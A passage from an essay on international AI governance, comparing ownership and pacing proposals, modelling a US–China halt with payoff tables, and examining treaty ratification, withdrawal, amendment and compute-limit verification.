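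A national Manhattan Project could start quickly too, but it would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live outside the United States. Bostrom compares the two plans using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction $p$ of the world's people share something equally and the rest get nothing, the coefficient is $1-p$. An American project would therefore have a coefficient of about 0.96, even if all Americans benefited equally. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

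MacAskill's coalition would do better than either on this measure. The coefficient would be roughly 0.80 to 0.85 if the coalition's governments divided their profits equally among their citizens, every other country was in good standing and nobody bought the remaining equity. So Bostrom's stronger argument against an Intelsat for AI is the time it would take.

Wide ownership would not necessarily mean wide control. For example, Bostrom imagines a company with classes of shares that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the founders held one share in a thousand, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have just over half the votes. Bostrom wants votes to be spread widely too, but founders might not agree. Shares would also be expensive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus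 set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, 1% of the company would cost $20 billion.

Bostrom concedes that shares are not currently enough to make America's rivals give up their own AI projects. They would reasonably fear that the United States might stop exporting its best systems. The promise not to nationalise the company would also be hardest to keep once the company had AGI. He would therefore like such promises written into treaties, and he thinks international standards and monitoring could develop alongside the companies. He mainly objects to governments jointly owning or running the project.

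### Pacing by companies and national law

In the September essay that called for a slower pace, Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to show the problems safety researchers needed to study. Current models do show them, and he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He also believes that AI has been advancing far faster since the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors.

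The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would have desks, badges and access similar to employees'. Agreements with China would probably begin with narrow subjects, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They might later include a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that Amodei also wants a global standards body, though he admits it would be hard to give it "real teeth".

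The Indian Express reports that Amodei hopes a growing American lead over the next three to five years will make it easier to negotiate limits with China. But he fears an extremely destructive swarm of AI agents could appear within a year, which would leave companies and national laws to deal with it largely on their own.

His November essay proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and broader limits on the pace of frontier AI development. American states could pass stricter laws, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports much of this but doubts that reports and tests would constrain a company that set out to game them.

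Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. A pause that included everyone would remove the first reason, and the delay to benefits matters less if the pause is short. His case against a global pause therefore depends heavily on whether AI can be built safely and whether anyone could verify that others had stopped. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe development was impossible.

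Governments would have less to do under the White House accord than under Amodei's proposal. President Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for fixing problems. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law.

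The accord is not legally enforceable, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). It also has no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could choose a lenient auditor. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, still describes the accord as a positive step in many ways. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", Basu reports.

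Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors because bank supervision works through governments' power to impose serious penalties. Without such penalties, evaluators could reassure companies that want a shared slowdown but would not stop a company that would rather win the race.

| Proposal | What governments would do | International agreements |
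|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Regulate companies and protect foreign shareholders | Optional, for standards, monitoring and investors' rights |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Pass safety laws, help companies coordinate and restrict chip exports | Narrow ones with China first, perhaps a speed limit later |
| White House accord | Nothing binding | Not part of the accord |
| Fist and colleagues | Set danger thresholds and support verification technology | Prepare for them in case they become necessary |

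### Evidence that would favour central or dispersed control

These plans could be combined with an international body that has limited powers. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement, says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The harder choice is whether one organisation should control the most powerful AI.

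Researchers at Forethought have used the danger of concentrated power to argue both for and against centralising AI development. MacAskill favours a coalition partly because its members could restrain a leader who wanted to become a dictator. But Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024) that merging Western projects would concentrate power by removing the competition between them. Both arguments can be right, because a coalition would spread power more widely than a US government project but less widely than several competing companies.

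Suppose there is a chance $\ell$ that one company gets so far ahead that nobody else could stop it, and a chance $c$ that someone who wants to seize power captures that company. A central project with a chance $C$ of capture is then safer, as far as seizures of power are concerned, only if

$$C < \ell c.$$

If the chance $\ell$ that one company pulls away is 20%, the central project must be at least five times as hard to capture as the leading company. If $\ell$ is close to 100%, the project only has to be slightly harder to capture.

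The most useful evidence would therefore be whether the gap between leading companies widens as AI does more of their research. If the first company to automate its research quickly left the others behind, competition would no longer restrain it, and the case for a central project with strong safeguards would be much better. If competitors stayed within a few months of each other, they could continue to restrain one another. Governments could also learn something about $C$ by hiring people to try to defeat a central project's safeguards before the project had anything dangerous to protect.

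When an evaluator finds a serious problem in a model just before its release, and a competitor is about to release its own, the company's response should help show whether companies can slow down without a treaty. If the company waits even though it loses customers, that would be good evidence for Amodei's approach. If companies repeatedly release such models anyway, voluntary pacing has failed, and governments would need penalties that also apply to foreign competitors.

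## Which countries would have to take part

Rules that also bind foreign competitors need the consent of foreign governments, and the proposals differ on which governments should take part. The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China, which could then admit other countries. MacAskill's coalition starts with the United States and eight allies, some of which are essential suppliers to the chip industry. Hausenloy and colleagues would open their treaty to every country, and Stubb would personally prefer a body within the UN.

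### Who could break the limit

About 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. The American share of new computing power rose from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses the same data.

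Smuggling makes China's share of the world's AI computing power uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a middle estimate of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a world total equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, so China could have from about 9% to 17%, which would be the second-largest share on any of these figures.

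The 18% that went to the rest of the world equals about 3 million H100s, which could perform about $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in a month, 3,000 times the MIRI limit. Dozens of countries could find the roughly 965 chips needed for a month-long run at that limit, but perhaps only the United States and China could soon gather the 965,000 needed for one at MacAskill's. A treaty would therefore need more countries if its limit were lower. The United States and China could enforce MacAskill's limit almost alone, while enforcing MIRI's would take nearly every country with a large data centre.

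American law could cover some of the chips in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI computing power. They run data centres in many countries, and the US government could order them to obey a limit everywhere, though host governments might object.

The supply of new chips depends on even fewer countries. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the world's AI computing power and that TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory. According to Live Trading News' *The China Chip Shock* (2026), the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung have 50% and 33% of that market, and the American company Micron has nearly all the rest. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where ASML makes its chipmaking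 machines, could therefore cut most countries off from new chips. The world's AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a country that got no new chips would lose more than two thirds of its share within a year.

China can partly replace these suppliers, but not well. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate that only 26% of the advanced chips from China's main manufacturer work, compared with 90% at TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (The Standard, 2026). If each were half as powerful as an H100, these chips could complete about 300 runs at the MIRI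 limit every month. So the suppliers could keep China behind the frontier, but they couldn't hold it to a low limit without its consent.

China is less far behind in models than in chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. Test scores may make Chinese models look better than they are, though. In July, Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that an earlier version of Kimi was about six months behind overall, while Raschka's method gives 95 days. Leading companies may also have better models that they have not released.

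Because anyone can download Kimi, a country with no AI industry can start about three months behind the frontier. The MIRI draft would allow up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training on such a model, which about 97 chips could do in a month. This is another reason a strict halt would need many members.

### When rivals would both accept a halt

A government will probably join if it values a share in the treaty's decisions and benefits more than racing to build advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. An example with invented numbers, which leaves out war, shows how much a government's choice depends on the danger of losing control.

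Suppose two rivals, A and B, value a shared halt at 0, winning the race at 50 and losing it at −50. The winner has a 30% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both countries get −200. If both race, each is equally likely to win. A country that races alone can then expect $0.7 \times 50 - 0.3 \times 200 = -25$. The table gives the expected results for both countries, with A's first.

| | B halts | B races |
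|---|---|---|
| A halts | 0, 0 | −95, −25 |
| A races | −25, −95 | −60, −60 |

A and B each do better by halting if the other halts, so both would accept a halt they could trust. But if B races, A gets −60 by racing and −95 by halting. A should therefore stay in the treaty only if it thinks the chance of B cheating is below about 42%.

If the chance of losing control is only 10%, racing alone is worth 25, and each country would race even if it fully trusted the other. At any risk below 20%, both would still race unless the treaty offered them enough to halt. Suppose each gained 40 from a halt that both kept, for example through shared AI products and a say in how people use them. Each would then halt if it thought the chance of the other cheating was below 25%. A country that could never win the race would need a much smaller benefit.

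A halt becomes more fragile as more countries become able to break it. Suppose each capable country has an independent 5% chance of cheating, and any cheater would be as dangerous as country B. When the risk of losing control is 30%, country A should still halt if there are ten such countries, because the chance that at least one cheats is 40%. With eleven, the chance is 43%, and A should race. Chip controls would help by reducing the number of countries able to cheat, but leaving capable countries out of the treaty would not, since they could race anyway.

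### Three places to start

| Starting group | Speed | Legitimacy | Share of AI computing power | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Fast if both want a deal | Low in other countries | About 82% | Either can refuse |
| Democracies and chip suppliers | Probably the fastest | Fairly high among members, low in China | At least 72% if the United States joins | China races harder |
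| All states | Slow | High | Up to 100% | Weak rules, or none |

An agreement between the United States and China alone could cover most of the world's AI computing power. Rendall and colleagues think both countries have a vital interest in avoiding a race. They also see little in China's public behaviour to suggest that it is trying to build superintelligence first, and say American technology companies have promoted the claim that it is. If they are right, China may be easier to persuade than many Americans assume. But public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, so the United States would still want to check for them.

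Other countries would resent rules that two governments had written for them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests a partial solution. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967, and other countries obtained changes before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. The process was quick, and most of the world eventually joined. However, France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, stayed out until 1992. Countries near the frontier of AI development would have to join an AI treaty much sooner than that.

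A club of democracies and chip suppliers could form without waiting for China. The founding members MacAskill proposes include close allies that already share secrets, so they could probably agree sooner. But China might respond by racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if it believes the United States is. In the payoff table, if country A is a coalition that has decided to build superintelligence, country B does better by racing (−60) than by holding back (−95). To persuade B to hold back, the coalition would have to offer trade and profits worth more than the difference of 35, and B would have to believe that the coalition would keep its promises after winning.

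Democracies could also form a club without the United States. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy group AI Safety Connect, argues in the Korea Times article *AI race needs a brake pedal* that middle powers should pool their money, computing power and researchers. He thinks this would give them more influence and a legitimate role in verification. Middle powers could also agree on standards, as the leaders behind the Støre–Stubb statement want. But together they have less than a fifth of the world's AI computing power, so restraining themselves would do little to limit the development of the most advanced AI. Miailhe treats their cooperation as an addition to talks between the United States and China.

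Including all states from the start would give the treaty the most legitimacy, and many governments are now interested in AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September mentioned AI, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. But agreement among so many governments would take longer, and they might settle for rules weak enough for all of them to accept.

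Taiwan would also have trouble joining a UN treaty because it is not a UN member. Fisheries agreements have got around this problem. For example, China and Taiwan both belong to the commission that manages tuna fishing in the western and central Pacific, where Taiwan takes part as a "fishing entity".

Miailhe's preferred precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no binding limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and mainly gave governments common definitions and a way to compare data. Researchers announced the ozone hole a few weeks later, and in 1987 governments agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. AI may be harder, because producers of the ozone-damaging chemicals could develop and sell substitutes, while a company can't replace superintelligence with something safer that does the same job.

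The Montreal Protocol also had a useful threshold for taking effect, which was ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty that needed countries with two thirds of the world's computing power could not take effect without the United States, but it could without China. Even a requirement of 85% would not guarantee that China took part. If the treaty needs both countries, it should name them, but it should not name many more. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it has never taken effect because several of them have refused.

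### Where governments stood in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about the dangers of AI but have not agreed to limit its development. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House's account, in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), both include the dialogue and the channel.

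Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent also said that competition over AI would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

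Trump does not seem to want a halt. After the September talks he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above most estimates from test scores, and did not want to share technology with China. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg. These statements suggest he might accept narrow agreements with China but reject anything that would end the American lead. A president who expects to win the race and keep control of the result is in a position close to the 10% version of the payoff example, in which a treaty has to offer large benefits.

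His administration is also wary of the UN. On September 23, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. According to the Center on International Cooperation, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned at the meeting that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

China is publicly more supportive of an international body. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that in September Xi called for AI to remain "always under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Chinese state media, reports that he repeated the point in Shenzhen. China also has its own treaty organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It is legally further along than any Western plan,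 but its aims do not include limiting development, and the United States is unlikely to accept rules from a body based in Shanghai. China has not said how much of its own AI development it would give up.

Britain wants to use the G20, which includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU. Prime Minister Burnham will try to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the group in 2027. The plan, set out in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, has four parts:

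- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first part resembles what Xi has called for, and Trump has accepted a similar principle for military decisions. Agreement on general wording is therefore plausible, but the principle would not determine whether a company could start its next training run. Timing is a bigger problem because the leaders' summit is in November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world can't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain's AI Security Institute had told him that AI improving itself without human involvement had come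 much closer in recent months. The institute plans to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The UN's scientific panel, like the Commission on Frontier AI that Ho and colleagues imagined, can give governments a common set of facts but cannot make rules. In September it published an account of the attack on Hugging Face. Shared facts can still help to produce a treaty. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention in 1992, although it contained no binding limits on emissions.

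Of these efforts, the Manchester Compact looks most likely to produce an international body soon. The G20 could announce a standards organisation like Trager's, and governments could back it with a treaty later. A body that limits frontier development would more likely come from the talks between the United States and China, because no such limit would work without both countries.

The Cold War gives some reason to hope that such talks can progress quickly. In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline for emergencies, and less than two months later they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the previous autumn, so the hotline itself probably contributed little.

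## How a treaty would bind governments and companies

A treaty binds states, usually some time after their leaders have signed it. But companies train nearly all of the most powerful AI models, and they have to obey a treaty only once their governments have turned it into law. Most proposals barely mention these national laws.

### From signature to legal force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the rules for making treaties. The United States never ratified it, but according to Mulligan's report for Congress, *International Law and Agreements* (2023), American courts and officials generally accept much of it as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

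A state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. This duty ends if the state makes clear that it won't join. Once the treaty is in force, each party must carry it out in good faith and can't use its own laws as an excuse for breaking it. For example, a US president could not excuse a forbidden training run by pointing out that Congress had never banned it.

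A treaty can take years to gain legal force after it is signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. If training compute grew fourfold a year, the largest runs would become 256 times larger during a four-year wait. Companies might also hurry to finish their biggest runs before the ban. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets governments avoid the delay by applying a treaty provisionally before it takes effect, but an American president could do this only as far as existing US law allowed.

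### How the United States would join

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important treaties, and it is unlikely to refuse one that Xi wants. An American president has less control over the result. Mulligan describes four ways for the United States to make a binding agreement:

| Route | Who must agree | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice the president, though courts have never settled this |
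| Agreement approved by Congress | President and both houses, by ordinary legislation | Disputed, but presidents claim the power unless Congress has limited it |
| Agreement under an earlier treaty | President, using authority in that treaty | President, unless the Senate set conditions |
| Agreement by the president alone | President | President |

More than 90% of American international agreements take one of the last three routes. Congress used ordinary legislation to approve the North American Free Trade Agreement and, in 1972, a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. An AI agreement could probably follow these examples, but no court has held that a president may always choose this route over a Senate vote. Some scholars argue that arms control needs the Senate's consent.

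Avoiding the two-thirds vote would also help less than it seems, because most bills need 60 senators to end debate, compared with 67 for a treaty if everyone votes. If Democrats held 56 seats, they would need four Republicans for a bill and eleven for a treaty.

The extra votes needed for a treaty may not make it last longer. The mainstream legal view, according to Just Security, is that a president can leave a treaty without asking the Senate if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate nor Congress has restricted it. Even a restriction might not bind the president. When Congress required a waiting period before the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights over military sites, the Justice Department concluded that the requirement interfered with the president's powers, according to Lawfare.

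Senate approval gives a treaty little protection against a president who wants to leave it. The Senate unanimously approved the UN climate convention in 1992, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026), but President Trump began withdrawing from it in January 2026. His government gave formal notice the next month, and the exit takes effect on February 27, 2027, according to E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026).

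Ordinary legislation is harder to undo than a treaty. If Congress banned large training runs to carry out a treaty, a president could leave the treaty but could not repeal the ban without Congress. The president might still decline to enforce it, but a company that broke it would risk prosecution under the next administration. Supporters of a treaty should care at least as much about the domestic law as about the Senate vote, and make sure that the law doesn't expire when the treaty does.

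### Laws that reach companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good model because it also had to control private companies. Its Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to ban everyone on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and to punish violations. Each party must also apply these penalties to its own citizens abroad, help other parties with legal cases, set up a national authority to liaise with the international organisation, and tell that organisation which laws it has passed.

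The staff setting up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) drafted model wording to help governments put the Chemical Weapons Convention's bans into national law. It starts with "No person shall" and repeats the bans almost word for word. According to OPCW guidance, the penalties may be criminal or administrative.

An AI law could use the same method, but it would need more detail because most uses of AI would remain legal. A national regulator would have to license training runs between the treaty's lower and upper limits, and companies that rent out chips would have to refuse customers without a licence. The law would also need a precise way to count FLOP. Otherwise a company could split one run into several and claim each was below the limit.

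The penalties for forbidden training runs would have to be large. If a company expects to gain $G$ from a run and has a probability $d$ of getting caught, a fine of $F$ deters it only if $dF > G$. With a gain of 10 billion dollars and a 25% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed 40 billion dollars. Many companies could not pay that, so governments would probably also need to seize the model and threaten managers with prison.

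Inspectors would need a legal right to enter private property. Scher and colleagues want a country to admit them to a suspected site within 24 hours, so American judges would need to issue warrants quickly when an owner refused. The American law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for warrants, but Congress passed it in October 1998, 18 months after the convention took effect. The law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A similar exception for AI could keep inspectors out of the most important laboratories, even though refusing them would break the treaty.

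The convention requires a country to punish its citizens, but not its companies, for violations abroad. This gap would matter more for AI. An American company could set up a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, hire foreigners and train a forbidden model there. An AI treaty should therefore also cover companies and any foreign businesses they control.

The AI drafts are less complete than the convention on these points. Scher and colleagues would require each party to have an agency that punishes restricted research, and to pass any laws needed for this. Their draft also sets a general duty to ban training runs and stop others from carrying them out. But it deals well with a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third, since each of the three governments would have to stop its part of any prohibited research.

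Miotti's 2023 draft requires "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty and leaves the rules on access for outside investigators to later negotiations. In the Forethought draft, for MacAskill's coalition, members promise to train models above the limit only with approval. Read literally, this promise covers governments but not private companies. MacAskill's summary makes clear that he wants members to ban all training runs above the limit outside the project, so better wording would fix this.

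### Gaps in the three drafts

Many of the clauses that determine how strong a treaty is come at the end, after the limits and inspections. Where a treaty has no rule of its own, the Vienna Convention often supplies one:

| Clause | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | Forethought | If the treaty has no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | None | 60 days after the second ratification | None | All states that negotiated the text must consent |
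| Reservations | None | None | None | Allowed if compatible with the treaty's purpose |
| Amendment | Consensus of the Executive Council | None, but yearly reviews of the limits | Two-thirds of votes | Binds only the parties that accept it |
| Disputes | The council decides | Negotiation or other peaceful means | None | No general procedure |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, after giving up chips | Six months' notice | None | Only if the parties intended it or the treaty's nature implies it, with 12 months' notice |

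Miotti's treaty could take effect once only Iceland and Kenya had ratified it. This would not harm other countries, but the first members would give up large models while the United States and China kept building them. The other two drafts risk delay instead, because a treaty usually takes effect only after every country that negotiated it has ratified it. All nine of MacAskill's founders would presumably negotiate the text, so any one of them could delay the coalition by not ratifying. The usual rule works well for Scher and colleagues' plan if the United States and China negotiate alone, because the plan needs both. If thirty countries took part in the drafting, any of them could hold it up.

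A state joining a treaty can make a reservation, which is a statement that excludes or changes some of its obligations. For example, a government might accept a compute limit but exempt its armed forces. Other parties could object that this defeats the treaty's purpose, but Miotti's draft has no court to settle the dispute. Under the Vienna Convention, a party that doesn't object within 12 months has normally accepted the reservation. The rule is stricter if the treaty creates an organisation, because the organisation must then approve any reservation. The United States and China could therefore each veto reservations to the draft by Scher and colleagues. In MacAskill's coalition, the United States might be able to approve its own reservations, because it has a majority of the votes and the draft doesn't list reservations among the major decisions.

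Banning reservations would be a simple improvement to all three drafts, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the US Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the treaty in 1997, including one that prevents inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Senators could demand that foreign inspectors never see a company's training code, which Scher and colleagues want developers to hand over before large training runs.

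Scher and colleagues propose the most detailed procedure for disputes. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for a reply. If the explanation wasn't good enough, the Executive Council would decide whether there had been a violation. But the council would act by consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. An independent panel of judges could at least state publicly that one of them had broken the treaty, even if nobody could force it to stop.

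### What North Korea did with three months' notice

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. No other country has to agree. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. On January 10, 2003, it announced that it was leaving and claimed that it had only one day left to wait. Many governments thought it had to give a full three months' notice again, which would have kept it in the treaty until April 10.

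North Korea restarted its reactor in February, after the inspectors had left. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April but took no action. North Korea said it finished extracting plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods by the end of June. Nothing in the treaty required it to hand over the fuel or the reactor before leaving. The notice period gave other countries a warning, but they couldn't agree on how to respond.

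Miotti, like Scher and colleagues, copies the phrase about supreme interests and requires longer notice. Longer notice helps, but what a country can keep when it leaves matters more. A country with 100,000 chips, each sustaining $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, could pass the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit in about seven hours and reach $10^{27}$ FLOP in less than ten months. North Korea tested a bomb almost four years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under Miotti's draft, a country could spend its six months' notice buying chips and preparing its code, as long as it reported any large collections of chips and waited until the last day to begin the forbidden run.

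Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a departing country to first remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. This is a big improvement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a government that wants to leave in order to race would probably keep its chips and break the treaty instead. Scher and colleagues therefore mention stronger options, such as locks that stop chips from working unless several countries keep approving them, or placing important data centres in other countries. These would work even if the departing government refused to cooperate, but they would also make joining less attractive, especially to the United States and China, which have the most chips to lose.

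A treaty could also collapse without anyone formally leaving. Under the Vienna Convention, if one party's serious violation radically changes the position of every other party, each of them may suspend its own obligations. A secret attempt to build superintelligence would probably qualify, and the other members could then lawfully race to build it too. A treaty can set its own rules for violations, so an AI treaty could require members to keep to the limits for a fixed period while they tried to stop the violator.

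### Changing the limits without a new ratification

A compute limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Ordinary treaty amendments are poorly suited to this because they bind only the parties that accept them. China could remain at $10^{24}$ FLOP while the United States moved to $10^{23}$, and neither the US government nor US companies would tolerate that for long.

One alternative is a framework convention. Governments first join a treaty that sets general aims, creates institutions and provides for regular meetings, and later add protocols with specific limits, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Each protocol still needs the consent of the states it binds, but agreeing on one can be easier because the institutions already exist. In the United States, a protocol may not need another Senate vote. Presidents Obama and Biden relied on the 1992 climate convention to justify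 joining the Paris Agreement without one, AP reports.

This shortcut has limits. Mulligan notes that senators have sometimes objected that an earlier treaty didn't authorise the agreement a president made under it. Such agreements are also easy to leave, and Trump has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement twice. His withdrawal from the climate convention makes rejoining harder, because only parties to the convention can join the agreement. A future president who wanted to return would have to settle whether the Senate's 1992 consent to the convention still counted.

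A second method lets the members or a technical body change some rules for everyone. Under the Montreal Protocol, a large majority can speed up cuts in chemicals that the protocol already controls. The change binds every party without ratification, normally after six months. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each country accepts for itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure for its lists of chemicals. In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury. The convention's members agreed to add Novichok agents to the list in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, the compute needed to train a dangerous model would fall about twelvefold in that time.

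All three AI drafts allow faster changes. Scher and colleagues' plan includes 30-day emergency limits. Miotti would leave adjustments to an agency that doesn't exist yet. The organisation MacAskill proposes could change its own limit, apparently by a simple majority.

The objection to these arrangements is that states would accept rules they haven't seen. This is a serious objection to Scher and colleagues' draft, since the United States and China could amend the whole treaty, including its system of government, without the other parties' consent. A country that disliked the result could leave only by giving up its large chip clusters. Similarly, in MacAskill's coalition the United States could lower the limit on its own and shut down British or Japanese projects while the joint project continued. At first, the United States could also amend the treaty alone, unless the final text included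 the missing rule on the founders' consent.

American courts might not enforce such changes either. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's members about exemptions for a pesticide were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress would probably have to authorise a US regulator in advance to adopt each new compute limit.

Some treaties let a country opt out of changes to their rules. The World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks work this way, and the United States rejected a set of changes to them in July 2025. Opt-outs are tolerable when most of the benefit comes from the countries that accept a change, but a compute limit would be nearly useless if the United States or China rejected it.

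It would be better to limit the technical body's powers in the treaty itself. For example, governments could ratify a starting limit of $10^{25}$ FLOP that halves every year unless the members vote to stop it, and forbid the body to go below $10^{23}$ without a new ratification. Every parliament would then know the strictest rule it was accepting, and the limit would take between six and seven years to reach that floor. If a sudden advance made models below $10^{23}$ FLOP dangerous, however, governments would have to ratify a lower limit, which is the slow process they had been trying to avoid.

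## Whether a secret violation could be detected

An agreed limit is of little use if a country can secretly exceed it. For AI, verification involves five tasks: finding the chips that already exist, tracking new ones from the factory, inspecting the data centres that hold them, telling forbidden training from ordinary use, and checking that nobody is doing banned research. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that as limits get lower, finding hidden chips would be the first task to fail. Most of the proposals concentrate on monitoring chips that inspectors already know about.

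### Finding the chips that already exist

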